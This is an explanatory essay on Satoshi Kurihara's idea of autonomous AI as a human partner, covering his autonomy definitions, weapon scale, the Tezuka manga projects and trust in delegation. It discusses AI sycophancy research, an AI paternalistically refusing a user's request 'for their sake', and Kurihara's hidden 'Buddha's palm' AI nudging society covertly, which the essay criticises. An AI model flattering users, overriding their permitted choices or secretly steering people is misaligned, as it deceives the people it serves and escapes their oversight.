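# Satoshi Kurihara on autonomous AI as a partner for humans

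## Who is Satoshi Kurihara, and what does he mean by autonomous AI?

Satoshi Kurihara (栗原聡) is a Japanese computer scientist and a professor in Keio University's Faculty of Science and Technology. He argues that artificial intelligence is changing from a tool that people operate into an autonomous, general-purpose agent that lives alongside them. He calls this shared life *kyōsei* (共生), translated as "symbiosis" or "coexistence". His specialties, according to his Keio staff profile, include complex networks, ambient computing and distributed autonomous systems, in which many separate programs or machines ("agents") coordinate without a central controller. Much of his writing also draws on swarm intelligence, the capable behaviour that can emerge from a group of simple agents, as when an ant colony finds the shortest path to food.

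From its opening on 1 April 2021, Kurihara led a research centre at Keio University devoted to symbiosis with AI. The centre operated until 31 March 2025, and its ultimate goal was to upgrade humanity to "Humanity 2.0" through life with next-generation AI, according to Keio's *Center of Advanced Research for Human-AI Symbiosis Society (HASS)* (2025). "Humanity 2.0" is a reply to Society 5.0, the Japanese plan for a "smart" society that joins physical and online space. Kurihara objects that talk of society hides the individual people who make it up.

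On 28 June 2024 Kurihara became the twentieth president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), an academic society. He no longer holds the post. *Toward the Next Decade* is Yoichi Motomura's inaugural address as president for 2026, the society's fortieth year. The handover probably took place at the general meeting for which JSAI (2026) issued papers dated 29 June, since the society has changed presidents every second June since 2004.

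Three of his books are for general readers. The first, from 2019, is about AI weapons and is subtitled "The True Nature of Killer Robots". The second, from 2024, is about what AI cannot do. The third is an edited volume in which twelve researchers set out problems in the relationship between AI, people and society. In *AI Ethics*, Kurihara (2026) introduces that volume as "merely a starting point" and asks readers to complete it with their own thoughts.

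Kurihara sees the weapons and the companionship as two uses of one technical property, autonomy, which he has tried several times to define.

### Automatic and autonomous

Kurihara was already contrasting tool and companion in his previous post, at the University of Electro-Communications. His slides *AIネットワークの社会浸透に向けたシナリオ* ("Scenarios for the Spread of AI Networks through Society") set "AI as a slave (tool)" against "AI that lives with people" but define neither (Kurihara, 2017). A definition came four years later, in a paper for a research journal of Japan's communications ministry.

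In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("What the AI Threat Really Is, and the Symbiosis of People and AI"), Kurihara begins from ordinary Japanese usage. People speak of automatic washing machines and automatic driving, but not of autonomous washing machines. An automatic device and an autonomous one can look the same from outside, so he distinguishes them by where the goal is held. With an automatic machine, the goal stays with the person who made it. The maker of a washing machine wants clean clothes and builds in only the behaviour that produces them. An autonomous machine holds the goal itself and must also judge for itself which action suits the circumstances.

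Kurihara calls anything on the automatic side of that line tool-type AI (道具型AI). In 2021 he put all existing AI in this category, as an extension of the pocket calculator. A program that sells a stock when certain conditions hold is a tool, however intricate the conditions, because it carries out a procedure that somebody else wrote for their own purpose. He reasons the same way about jobs, arguing that people using AI, rather than AI itself, take other people's jobs.

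Kurihara's leading examples of autonomy are animals, which differ greatly in how much of it they have. An insect's goal is to stay alive, and it meets that goal with a fixed set of action sequences and inborn rules. When a signal arrives from its antennae, the matching rule triggers a sequence. He describes this as autonomy very close to the automatic. Humans have the same goal and are, in that sense, the same kind of system as insects. People rarely think about this goal, since they eat because they are hungry and do homework because they dislike being scolded, but he traces both behaviors back to staying alive.

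One difference is that a person has far more behaviours available and a far more complicated mapping from circumstances to behaviour. Another is that people learn from experience, changing how they react and adding new behaviours. Kurihara therefore suggests, as a stricter test, that perhaps only a system that can try out various behaviours and acquire new ones in pursuit of its goal deserves to be called autonomous. Animals that learn pass this test, but the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Sony's robot dog AIBO fail it, even though both look as if they had a will. Insects also fail, "roughly" speaking.

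The two tests give different results for the insect. It holds its own goal and picks actions to suit its surroundings, so it should pass the first, but the second puts it in the same class as the vacuum cleaner. Learning seems to be the main criterion, and Kurihara needed it because "holding a goal" is hard to apply to a machine, whose goal somebody had to put there. One could say that a Roomba holds the goal of a clean floor, or that its maker does, and inspecting the Roomba wouldn't settle the matter. But an engineer can check whether it can acquire a behaviour that nobody installed.

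Kurihara (2020) drew this distinction more loosely in an earlier talk under the same title, *AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生*. He accepted that automatic AI contains a goal, but only a simple one, while autonomous AI has a "meta" goal. Autonomous AI generates its own actions to solve a problem, looks for the data it needs and learns from it, and combines past experience to find new methods. In this version, the two kinds differ in how abstract the goal is and how much the system can do with it, so autonomy is a matter of degree. The 2021 version distinguishes them by whose goal it is, which sounds like a difference in kind, but his examples fit the earlier version better.

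Neither version involves consciousness. Kurihara thinks the impression of consciousness confuses people. They see a Roomba or an AIBO move about, assume it is conscious and self-directed, and then imagine that it might hurt them. In his view, much of the fear of AI is fear of an autonomous machine that did not yet exist.

### A knife that picks its own blade

In the 2020 talk, Kurihara divided AI into tool-type, specialised AI, which included everything available at the time, and autonomous, general-purpose AI, which nobody had built. ChatGPT didn't fit either category, because it was a general-purpose tool that could answer almost any kind of question but did nothing until somebody typed one in.

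In the 2024 paper *人と AI の共生がもたらす社会変容* ("The Social Change that Symbiosis between People and AI Will Bring"), Kurihara explains autonomous AI by first comparing a general-purpose tool to a Swiss army knife on a camping trip. The knife has a blade for every job, but the camper has to decide which one to open and when, and a clumsy camper will get less out of it than a deft one. Autonomous AI would be a knife that understood the situation and picked the blade itself.

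To act on its own initiative, Kurihara argues, a machine must contain a goal that gives it a reason to act, which the AI of 2024 lacked. For living things, that goal is survival. For an AI, the human designer provides the goal, and Kurihara expects it to be abstract, such as "keep the house clean" or "support my work." The AI then reads the situation, turns the abstract goal into concrete "subgoals," and carries them out at the best moment and in the best way. Kurihara wants this because people like an easy life and find giving detailed orders a nuisance. The same ability would let an AI offer *omotenashi*, the Japanese hospitality that meets a need before the guest mentions it.

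Under this definition, the machine chooses its own subgoals, but a person still sets its ultimate goal. Kurihara warns in the same paper that humans could lose control entirely if an AI came to rewrite that goal.

Kurihara also says that an autonomous AI must respond at once to changes around it and be able to deliberate, switching between the two as needed. He borrows psychologists' labels for fast and slow thought, System 1 and System 2. In his view, ChatGPT by itself fell short because it could reason only over knowledge it had acquired beforehand. People, by contrast, keep taking in sights and sounds while they think, and can change course when something unexpected happens.

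In his 2021 paper, Kurihara held that autonomy was a different technology from machine learning. He found this somewhat encouraging for Japan, which he thought had fallen far behind the United States and China in machine learning but was still level with them in autonomy. By his 2024 paper, he was pointing to developers who were building autonomous agents from large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which came from the same field of machine learning where he had said Japan was behind. He now thought full autonomy was not far off, though he maintained that a finished AI need not consist of a language model alone.

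### From the pistol to the Terminator

Kurihara's most detailed scale of autonomy is for weapons. It appears in the 2020 talk and runs from type A to type G, with two intermediate types marked by a prime.

| Type | What the weapon does | Kurihara's comparison or comment |
|---|---|---|
| A | A person pulls the trigger and operates the weapon directly throughout | Pistols |
| B | A person pulls the trigger, but much of the process runs automatically | Tomahawk and homing missiles; also air conditioners |
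| C | The weapon follows its program to the end, including the trigger, and cannot handle anything the programmers did not foresee | "Roomba type" |
| C′ | As C, but the program selects among several goals to suit the situation | "General-purpose Roomba type" |
| D, D′ | Several weapons of type C or C′ work together | The group may behave in ways nobody planned |
| E | The weapon receives a goal and decides its own actions to reach it | "Terminator type" |
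| F | Several weapons of type E work together | Beyond human control, and unrealistic |
| G | The system receives a meta-goal, generates goals of its own and pursues them | The way to superintelligence |

Arms control discussions usually call everything from type C onward an autonomous weapon, because no person pulls the trigger. Kurihara also uses that label for type C, but he adds "automatic weapon" in brackets, which is the correct name by his own definition. A type C weapon can kill without a human decision at the moment of firing and still be no more autonomous, in his sense, than a vacuum cleaner. A ban on weapons that fire without a human decision would therefore not necessarily cover the same weapons as a ban on those that meet his definition of autonomy.

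Autonomy in Kurihara's sense begins with type E. He notes that this type is convenient for commanders, who need only supply the goal, but asks whether any army would really use a weapon without a guarantee of complete control. The "Terminator" label fits the description of type E. Alongside that label, he says that this is the autonomous weapon the general public imagines, and that AI that lives with people is also at this level.

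That second remark is the most uncomfortable part of the classification, and it follows from what he says about housework. A machine that can keep a house clean without instructions and a type E weapon both have to work out how to achieve someone else's goal in circumstances their designers did not list. If an engineer removed this ability from the household machine to make it safe, the result would be something like a Roomba.

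The classification also clarifies the knife example. Although a type C′ weapon selects among goals to fit the situation and seems to have a will of its own, Kurihara says it is basically still type C. A knife that chose its blade from a built-in table of situations would therefore be automatic. To be autonomous, it would have to cope with a job missing from the table.

It is less clear that his partner AI stays at type E. The AI in the 2024 paper derives concrete goals from an abstract one it is given, and in the 2020 talk he said that autonomous AI has a meta-goal. Both descriptions sound much like type G, which he included only for reference and described as a step toward superintelligence. He might reply that subgoals are really actions, or that "keep the house clean" is too narrow to count as a meta-goal. But he doesn't draw such a line in either work, and drawing one would be harder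 if people gave more abstract instructions.

By 2025 he thought the weapons had moved along the scale. In *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット* ("AI Robots that Cross the Border between Science Fiction and Reality"), Kurihara (2025) showed the table again to a Japanese academic society for security and trade, dated it to 2019, and added, with evident regret, that events had unfolded as expected. He also said that if only results matter, military AI will become fully autonomous and distributed, and people will give only highly abstract commands. He describes the housekeeper in the same way. In the introduction to *AI Ethics*, Kurihara recounts that there were moves at the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons before the invasion of Ukraine, but then armies used them and the world saw their advantages.

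### The agents of 2026

Kurihara's term has also become a label for products. Saito (2026), in *【AIの現在地】AI進化の歴史* ("Where AI Stands Now: A History of AI's Evolution"), a September post by an IT trainer, uses 自律型AI, the same Japanese words, to translate "agentic AI". In Saito's example, a user asks an agent to arrange next week's business trip and see the expense claim through, without specifying the steps. The agent breaks the task into steps, checks the dates in a calendar, searches the web, books the ticket on the airline's site and enters the trip in the expenses system. The example illustrates what such agents are for and is specific enough to compare with Kurihara's conditions, but Saito gives no measurements of how often they succeed.

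The agent clearly chooses its own subgoals. Nobody told it to open the calendar before the airline's site, and it works through the whole chain without a person directing each step. It also partly answers his objection to ChatGPT, because it reasons from what the calendar and the website show at that moment as well as from what it learned in training. If the flight is full, it can look for another. This puts it beyond type C′, whose program covers only the situations that somebody foresaw, and at or near type E.

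It is more doubtful that Saito's agent has a lasting goal. It waits for a request, and once it has booked the trip and filed the claim, it has no goal left. Kurihara's autonomous AI has a standing goal and acts on it unprompted, much as an insect must keep working to stay alive or a house must be cleaned again and again. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a user can give an agent a standing instruction and have it run every morning. That a person wrote the instruction would not disqualify the agent, since in Kurihara's scheme a person always sets the top goal. Whether an agent has a lasting goal then depends largely on how people deploy it.

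Learning during use is the harder condition to meet. The language model inside an agent normally keeps the same parameters from one task to the next, so it doesn't learn from the tasks it performs. Developers get round this by letting agents keep notes, and an agent that writes itself a small program to deal with an awkward website has, in a sense, acquired a behaviour that nobody installed. Kurihara does not say whether that would satisfy him. On a strict reading of the 2021 test, an agent without such aids is like an insect with a very large repertoire of behaviours. Type E requires only that the machine decide its own actions in pursuit of the goal it receives, without any need to learn. By that standard, the autonomous AI that Kurihara described in 2020 as not yet built already exists.

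## Why does he want AI to be a partner rather than a tool?

Software that books a business trip starts work when its user asks. Kurihara wants an AI partner to start before the user asks, which he calls *omotenashi*.

### Tea before anyone asks

In *Alignment Difficulty of Scaling Swarm-AI*, a talk on AI governance, Kurihara (2024) explained *omotenashi* with everyday examples. Someone who wants a drink hears "You seem thirsty" and gets tea. Someone looking for the station gets directions before asking. In another example, a person slips and a robot extends its hand just in time to prevent the fall. The person reaches out too, expecting the robot to have understood.

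Kurihara contrasts this with a "cooperative" robot that packs lunch boxes beside a human worker. He considers it an advanced tool because it only performs predetermined actions and cannot adjust when the worker moves differently.

In the talk, Kurihara says, "Only an autonomous AI can perform OMOTENASHI." Even a chatbot that knew everything about tea would still wait for a prompt. In his 2024 paper, he adds that AI will need to simulate what another person is thinking, as people do, and that people can even simulate how the other person sees them.

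The claim is partly true by definition, because he defines *omotenashi* as interacting "autonomously and adaptively". Apart from that definition, it is too strong. An airbag protects a driver before the driver can ask, yet it is only automatic, like a washing machine. Engineers could probably build an automatic tea-server too, with a thermometer and a timer. The argument works better for a helper that has to deal with the thirst, the lost traveller, the fall and whatever happens next, because nobody could list all those situations in advance.

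Kurihara's practical argument starts from Japan's ageing population. According to Keio University, his research centre wanted AI to provide labour alongside people in a country with few births, and to be a companion they could rely on every day. In the 2024 talk he uses farming as his example. Farmers are getting older and less able to do hard work. Farms could bring in industrial robots and operate like car factories, but Kurihara warns that "humanity will be destroyed", apparently meaning the human side of farming rather than the species. He wants the robots to adapt to human society ("When in Rome, do as the Romans do") and act with the farmer in mind.

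He makes a similar point about homes and offices in a column for the electronics company Omron, *From "tool-type" to "autonomous and general-purpose"*. He writes that an industrial robot in a home or office would feel like heavy construction machinery. He wants AI that people can deal with as easily as they talk to a relative or swap ideas with a colleague.

A shortage of workers is a reason to want machines that do the work, but not a reason to want considerate ones. If only the harvest mattered, the factory farm might well be the better choice, because it is easier to make a field predictable for a robot than to make a robot understand an old farmer's habits. Kurihara must also assume that the farmer should go on farming. If so, the robot has to work around someone who tires, changes plans and has done things a certain way for fifty years.

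### The parent and the sweet drink

A helper that acts unasked will sometimes do what its user did not want, so Kurihara thinks people must trust it in a different way. He argues that people trust a partner not to exploit them, whereas they trust a tool to work accurately. He describes trust in a partner as a feeling of reassurance that the AI is acting for their sake, even when it turns down a request.

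His example is a child in a park in summer who is hot and asks for juice. There is no danger of heatstroke, and the parent decides not to buy it because too many sweet drinks would harm the child's health in the long run. A tool-type AI would fetch the juice. Kurihara says people would stop using a tool that refused.

Unlike a child refused by a parent, however, an adult refused by an AI can cancel the subscription, so users can abandon a disobedient partner just as they would a disobedient tool. Kurihara answers that trust grows over many interactions, and that people are adaptable enough to come to accept an AI's judgement. That could work where the benefit of a refusal shows quickly. But the benefit of drinking less sugar takes years to appear, and the user can switch immediately to a rival product that complies.

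In Kurihara's scheme, the designer sets the AI's goal, and a company might choose "keep customers coming back". An AI with that goal would hand over the juice even if it were fully autonomous and excellent at reading people.

Researchers call AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy", and there is good evidence that users reward it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 leading models with people. When users asked for personal advice, the models affirmed the users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the requests involved deception or illegality. In three preregistered experiments, 2,405 participants discussed interpersonal conflicts, including real ones of their own. A single interaction with a sycophantic model made them less willing to take responsibility and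 repair the relationship, and more convinced that they were right.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic answers more and were more likely to return to that AI with similar questions, according to Stanford Report (2026). The Decoder reports that the effect didn't change when the AI used a neutral, machine-like tone or when participants were told that an AI had written the reply. Mountain View Voice's *That's a great point* (2026) quotes the researchers on the commercial consequence: "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement."

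The finding about trust is awkward for Kurihara because he identifies a good partner by the user's feeling that it is on their side, and these participants felt more trust in the model that was harming them. Users cannot tell from that feeling whether a partner cares about them or flatters them. They would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as who pays for the AI and whether its long-term users end up better off.

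Kurihara could fairly reply that these models were tools, and that a tool that endorses whatever its user did behaves much like the one that fetches the juice. The experiments also recorded what people said they would do after one conversation, whereas he has years of acquaintance in mind. But autonomy doesn't remove the commercial pressure, and a model has more material for flattery the longer it knows someone. Myra Cheng, who led the study, told the newspaper that developers could build a model that declines to answer interpersonal questions, but users wouldn't find it engaging. Kurihara predicts much the same of the tool that says no.

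### A manga from a nonsense plot

Kurihara also wants AI to be a partner so that it can help people create new ideas. He argues that efficiency has a limit and that saving time creates nothing by itself. In the 2024 paper, he suggests that Japan, which is short of resources and losing productive power, can recover its strength only by producing many innovations.

His main evidence is a comic from TEZUKA2020, a project to make a new Osamu Tezuka work. Tezuka, who drew *Astro Boy* and *Black Jack*, is one of Japan's best-loved manga artists. A team that included Kurihara, the memory-chip maker Kioxia and Tezuka's own studio started the project to mark thirty years since his death in 1989. Kurihara recalled in Keio University's magazine that the team's first slogan was a promise to revive Tezuka as an AI and have that AI make a manga. The goal then shifted to using AI as "a tool to augment human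 creativity", according to Google Arts & Culture's *The Philosophy Behind the Latest Osamu Tezuka x AI Project*. The AI would supply plots and character designs, and people would do the rest.

The studio's staff broke 130 self-contained Tezuka stories into thirteen phases each, according to Kioxia's *TEZUKA2020 VOL.3 Story* (2020). A program called the Automatic Scenario Building System learned from these data how the stories were put together. It generated a setting, a hero and a sequence of events to fill the phases. The team got more than 100 plots, but only about 20% made sense as stories.

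The researchers took a batch of plots to a production meeting and expected the creators to pick the coherent ones. The creators immediately rejected those, calling them dull or saying that anyone could have thought of them. Kurihara notes in his 2021 paper that many of the coherent plots were science fiction and that the creators found them monotonous. The creators instead praised a plot that the researchers had thought was nonsense.

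Kurihara included that plot in his 2020 slides. It is set in present-day Hibiya, in central Tokyo, and its theme is ancient Greece. The hero is a slightly cheerful, slightly strong boy whose "species" is philosopher and whose "attribute" is actor. He loses his memory while making a sacrifice to a god. He then rescues hostages, enjoys a brief peace, shuts somebody out, comes to ruin and recovers. Finally, he confronts a life-sustaining gas that cannot be found, and wins.

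This gave the writers the idea of a homeless hero and AI, which became *Paidon* (*Phaedo* in English), published in the weekly magazine *Morning* in February 2020. The hero's face came about in a similar way. Kurihara reports that the creators could not have designed it themselves, but recognised Tezuka's style in it when they saw it among the generated faces.

Kurihara concludes that people make new ideas by linking ones they already have, which he calls "seeds". Anyone can link seeds that lie close together, but the result is ordinary. Skilled creators can link seeds that lie far apart, so they can use a plot that an engineer would consider rubbish. In May 2026, Kurihara applied this idea to everyone else. He argued that brainstorming sessions bring fewer surprises than people expect because the participants chose one another, whereas a large language model contains far more seeds than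 any colleague does. It also answers immediately, while a writer who sends a draft to the production team may wait days for comments, by which time the story is no longer fresh in the writer's mind. Creators told him that instant replies seemed to change how they thought.

*Paidon* is a good story about creativity, but it is a single case, and professionals chose its plot from a large number of candidates and then did most of the inventing. Tezuka's son Macoto Tezka, who oversaw the project, likened the method to *sandaibanashi*, in which a comic storyteller builds a tale from three unrelated topics. The comparison is apt, but if three unrelated topics are enough for the storyteller, random topics might have been enough for *Paidon* too. The program also gave each plot a Tezuka-like structure, but the team would have had to try random topics to find out how much that structure mattered.

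The system was also a tool by Kurihara's definition. It had no information about who was in the meeting or what they were stuck on. People decided when to run it, brought its output to the meeting and judged the results. TEZUKA2020 therefore supports the use of AI as a creative aid but provides little evidence about autonomy. Kurihara expects an autonomous AI to do better because it would understand a person's situation and offer a suitable idea unprompted, whereas users need clever prompts to get surprising ideas from today's models. That is plausible, but the *Paidon* plot was useful partly because nobody had fitted it to the creators' tastes, and an AI that anticipated their wishes too well might have given them the coherent science fiction instead.

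### Black Jack, with a better model

The team tried again with much stronger software in TEZUKA2023, using the language model GPT-4 and the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a new episode of *Black Jack*, Tezuka's series about an unlicensed surgeon. The AI learned from the text of 200 episodes and 20,000 images of faces, according to Asia News Network's *AI helps create new 'Black Jack' Manga episode* (2023). People developed the plot in dialogue with the AI instead of choosing from finished plots, and human artists did all the drawing. The 32-page story is about a supposedly faultless artificial heart on which blood tumours grow. Macoto Tezka said he was surprised that the AI had clearly suggested the sanctity of life as a theme.

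When the researchers announced the project, they said that a conventional plot structure protects a story from failure but makes it ordinary, so they wanted odd, non-formulaic links between plot points, unwire.hk (2023) reported. Malay Mail (2023) reported that a note accompanying the finished episode called the AI "a good partner and assistant" and added that the AI could not read and enjoy the manga itself.

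Kurihara's group also asked professionals to try a story system built on GPT-4. Kawamura, Watanabe and colleagues (2024), in *創造性支援を目的とした物語構造分析に基づくインタラクティブなストーリー生成システムの提案* (a proposal for an interactive story generator to aid creative work), found that it wrote consistent stories that followed the user's input, but the stories lacked novelty and the characters lacked emotion. In 2020, by contrast, the program wrote mostly incoherent plots, but one of them was inspiring. By Kurihara's lesson about distant seeds, the GPT-4 system was a worse source of surprise than the earlier program, even though it used a better model.

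A separate project analysed 219 *Black Jack* stories using 43 basic plot patterns and five kinds of relationship between characters. Experts judged that the software built on this analysis had captured the features of Tezuka's work, according to *物語の展開パターンの結合の特徴に基づく構造の自動生成* ("Automatic Generation for Story Structures Based on Characteristics of Combination between Plot Patterns"). Their judgement concerns how well the software imitates Tezuka. Testing whether AI extends human creativity would require comparing what creators produce with and without such a system.

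Despite the earlier success, Kurihara worried in 2021 that a person who creates alongside a biased AI for a long time might start to create in a skewed way without noticing. He had compared this to subliminal influence in the 2020 talk. Cheng and colleagues later found something similar with advice. Their participants' judgement shifted after a single conversation with an AI they thought well of.

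### From ubiquitous to symbiotic computing

Kurihara places the AI partner in a sequence of three kinds of computing. In "ubiquitous" computing, help is available anytime, anywhere and to anyone, but the person has to start the exchange. In "ambient" computing, the system starts it. His slogan is that the help comes because it is now, because it is here and because it is you. The tea in the 2024 talk is an example of ambient computing.

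To do this, the system must watch people constantly and predict what they will do next. Everything it learns about when to offer them tea would also help a company sell them tea, so ambient computing makes it much more important that people can trust the system not to exploit them. Kurihara expects European regulators to put autonomous AI in their highest risk class, because it will interact actively with people and be closely involved in their thinking. He would still like Japan to develop it.

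Ambient computing helps from the background, like the black-clad stagehands of Japanese theatre, so people mistakenly believe that they themselves have become more capable. Kurihara hopes that the third kind, "symbiotic" computing, will actually make them more capable. An autonomous, general-purpose AI would live with people and support their creativity, and people would develop new abilities through the relationship.

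He calls this upgrade Humanity 2.0, though his numbering of the earlier versions varies. In the 2021 paper, all of humanity so far is version 1.0. In an essay for Omron, *人と AIとの共生創発がもたらす Humanity2.0* ("Humanity 2.0, Brought About by the Symbiotic Emergence of People and AI"), people before the Industrial Revolution are version 0.0 and industry brought 1.0. In both, living with autonomous AI leads to 2.0, and the merging of people with machines, an idea he takes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, would be 3.0.

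In the Omron essay, Kurihara explains that a tool cannot bring about the upgrade because its benefit always depends on the user's skill. He then cites TEZUKA2020 as a project in which he sensed the possibility of going further. Yet *Paidon* depended heavily on skill, since the engineers saw the same plots and could do nothing with the best one.

It is also unclear whether people themselves are supposed to become more capable, or only people working with AI. Kurihara wrote in 2026 that cars weaken people's legs and calculators weaken their arithmetic, even though a person with the machine can do more than before. Symbiotic AI might likewise let people do more with it while weakening their own abilities. If Humanity 2.0 means that people themselves become more creative, creators who have used such an AI for years should be able to link more distant ideas without it than they could before.

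## How much does he think people should let AI decide?

The creators of *Paidon* could discard any plot they disliked, but Kurihara expects people to eventually let AI make much larger decisions, and to accept some answers they would never have chosen themselves. He argues for this most fully in his 2024 paper, starting from the idea of scale.

### Cells, drivers and voters

Kurihara uses "scale" to mean a level of organisation. Cells make up organs, organs make up a body, and people make up a society. Each level emerges from the one below but has its own dynamics. Its members normally see only their own level, as an ant cannot see the trail it belongs to.

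1. What is best for individuals and what is best for society often conflict.
2. The higher level usually takes priority, because everything below depends on it. When a body dies, all its cells die too.
3. The politicians who decide for society are themselves individuals. They find it hard to adopt a policy that abandons many people, even one that would preserve society, so they favour individual interests.
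4. Humanity may therefore be unable to solve problems such as war and climate change unaided.
5. An autonomous AI could take individual interests into account and still propose drastic measures for society as a whole. With a tool, the user's own wishes might creep in.
6. If people had come to trust AI, they and their politicians could accept those measures.

Kurihara illustrates the conflict with surgery. A surgeon cannot operate on a stomach without killing the cells along the cut. His other example is Tesla. He reports that Elon Musk has never formally apologised for accidents involving Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, because Musk believes it makes society safer overall. Someone concerned only with individual victims would hold the system back until it was nearly perfect, and society would lose the added safety in the meantime.

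The surgery example leaves out consent. A patient agrees to the operation and enjoys the result, while the cells can neither agree nor object. In a society, the people being operated on would have to agree, and only people can enjoy a healthy society. The Tesla case is closer to politics. The man who speaks for society in that case also sells the cars, although statistics can be used to determine whether a driving system prevents more deaths than it causes.

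Kurihara's own history of government complicates the third step. Before the internet, he writes, only rulers could see society as a whole, and they sacrificed individuals to keep it stable. If they demanded too much, discontent grew until the order collapsed and new rulers took over. Today anyone can follow events across society and try to influence them. The reluctance he sees in politicians therefore comes partly from having to answer to the people a policy would hurt. That accountability obstructs bad drastic policies as well as good ones.

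Climate change does not fit the pattern neatly either. Most individuals would gain if every country cut its emissions, but each country would prefer the others to bear the cost. An AI that the Japanese trusted could add to the many proposals governments already have, but it could not bind a country whose citizens trusted a different AI with a different goal.

Kurihara had earlier made the opposite complaint, that talk of society hides individuals. In his Omron essay on Humanity 2.0, he also guessed that natural systems stay stable because walls separate their levels, and that the internet had broken through those walls. The AI in the 2024 paper would also work across levels. He seems to rely on its better judgement to reduce the instability the internet caused.

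### Trust, one success at a time

Kurihara doesn't expect people to hand over such decisions soon. In the 2024 paper, he predicts that people's trust in AI, meaning their confidence that it will not exploit them, will grow each time they accept its judgement and are glad they did. He expects them to delegate gradually, and only partially at first, starting with easy problems and moving to harder ones. He thinks it will eventually seem normal to leave a complex problem to an AI.

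Kurihara thinks people need reasons they can follow, and that such explanations will help more than transparency, which would mean showing how the system's internal workings produced a decision. He considers transparency impossible for a model with hundreds of billions or even trillions of finely adjusted parameters, and not much use even if it were possible. In 2021 he found the demand for transparency odd, because no engineer understands all the code of a modern operating system either, and he concluded that AI would have to monitor AI.

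He hopes that progress in causal inference, working out what causes what, will let AI supply such reasons. He illustrates this with the Japanese proverb "when the wind blows, the bucket-makers profit". In the traditional version, wind raises dust, dust blinds people, and the blind take up the shamisen, a lute covered in cat skin. With fewer cats there are more rats, which gnaw holes in the buckets. The proverb is an unfortunate example, because people often quote it to mock far-fetched reasoning. Each step is easy to follow, but the conclusion is absurd. An AI's explanation could have the same fault, and it might not describe how the system reached its answer.

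Kurihara anticipates the complaint that people who follow an AI's judgement are being used by it. He replies that technology already shapes how people think, and that smartphones practically tell them what to do. He sees trusting an AI and choosing to follow it as fundamentally different from being forced to. The official English abstract of *Social Transformation Emerged by the Symbiosis between Humans and AI* (Kurihara, 2024) describes delegation as "based on trust, not domination".

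That is a reasonable distinction. A patient who takes a doctor's advice has not lost control of their life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line, treating deference as disempowering only when it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

Their data also show that a user's approval proves little. The team used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Severe risks of disempowerment were rare. The most common, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got higher approval than average. Some people freely chose to send personal messages that the AI had written for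 them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A better test of willing consent in Kurihara's sense would be whether people still endorse the decision after living with its results.

### The Buddha's palm

Consent is harder to find in the image Kurihara uses to describe the ideal relationship. In the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, the monkey king Sun Wukong flies on a cloud to what he thinks is the end of the world. The great pillars he finds there turn out to be the Buddha's fingers, and he has never left the Buddha's palm.

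Kurihara calls the story a near miss, because the Buddha gives himself away. If the Buddha had watched over humanity without ever revealing himself, people would live by their own free will, and his occasional interventions would keep the world stable. Kurihara would like AI to become such a palm and to intervene through something like the nudges of behavioural economics, which change what people do without compelling them. Humanity might then solve global problems by its own efforts, though "of course", he adds, people would only believe that they had done so.

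This fits badly with the rest of his account. People cannot agree to an intervention they do not know about, and an AI cannot explain its part in a decision while concealing it. Hidden successes could not build trust in the AI either, because people would credit themselves. Kurihara notes that propaganda and subliminal messages are abuses of the same method. By design, the palm would influence people without their noticing, which is what had worried him after TEZUKA2020.

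The best defence is that people could consent in advance, as a smoker may ask a friend to hide the cigarettes without saying where. Kurihara's order of events allows for this, since people first learn to trust AI and the palm comes afterwards. But the smoker knows about the arrangement and can call it off. If people must keep believing that they act unaided, they have to forget the arrangement or never learn of it, and their children will not have agreed to anything. Kurihara could drop the secrecy without losing much. He says the important thing is that the AI intervenes, whether or not people notice, and many ordinary nudges work openly, as when an employer tells staff that it will enrol them in a pension unless they opt out.

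Under Kurihara's definition, the designer must also give the AI its goal. "Keep society stable" would not be enough. He admits that the higher level cannot ignore the lower one, and that the hard part is deciding how much weight to give individuals. Whoever writes the goal decides how many people's interests the AI may sacrifice, and for what. Kurihara's 2025 slides on AI robots still list how to set an AI's goal as an open question.

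A hidden AI's mistakes would be hard to notice. In his history of government, people knew a ruler had failed because they suffered, and they knew whom to blame and could revolt. Under a hidden AI they would still suffer, but they would blame one another or their politicians. The AI might detect its own error from the results if its goal was right. If the goal was wrong, the AI could be doing exactly what its designers had asked, and nobody outside would know that anything needed correcting.

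Kurihara argues that people need hardship and obstacles, as well as diversity, joy and sorrow, or they will have no incentive to move forward. He thinks they may have to make painful choices about humanity's survival based on what an AI proposes. He also tells readers that they must turn from cogs into motors if they do not want AI to replace them. It is hard to see how the palm would encourage this. If an AI decides, without telling them, which obstacles people may face, they get something like an exercise course, and they might try less hard if they found out.

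### Lavender

By 2026 Kurihara was writing more about the downsides of handing things over to AI. In April he warned that relying too much on AI weakens people's own ability to think, and complained that Japan had an accelerator for AI but hardly discussed brakes in education. In May he described how this decline reinforces itself. Offices first used ChatGPT to summarise documents and write minutes, tasks that require a person to read a long text and find what different opinions have in common. As those abilities weaken, people need AI more, until they leave everything to it. He expects a small group to use AI to create value while most people become dependent on it to some degree.

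Losing some skills matters more than losing others. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and who is no less in control of their life. But people need to be able to read and compare arguments to judge whether an AI's explanation is any good. Kurihara's plan for trust depends on this ability, which he now fears people are losing. Yet in the same May essay, he welcomes a division of labour in which AI does the reading and people concentrate on the decision.

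Kurihara uses Lavender, an AI system with which the Israeli military identified suspected militants in Gaza, as an example of how that division can go wrong. In his account, people at first checked the names one by one. But the system listed huge numbers of names every day and was fairly accurate, so the military came to depend on it and gradually dropped the human checks. He says this may have increased civilian deaths from mistaken bombing.

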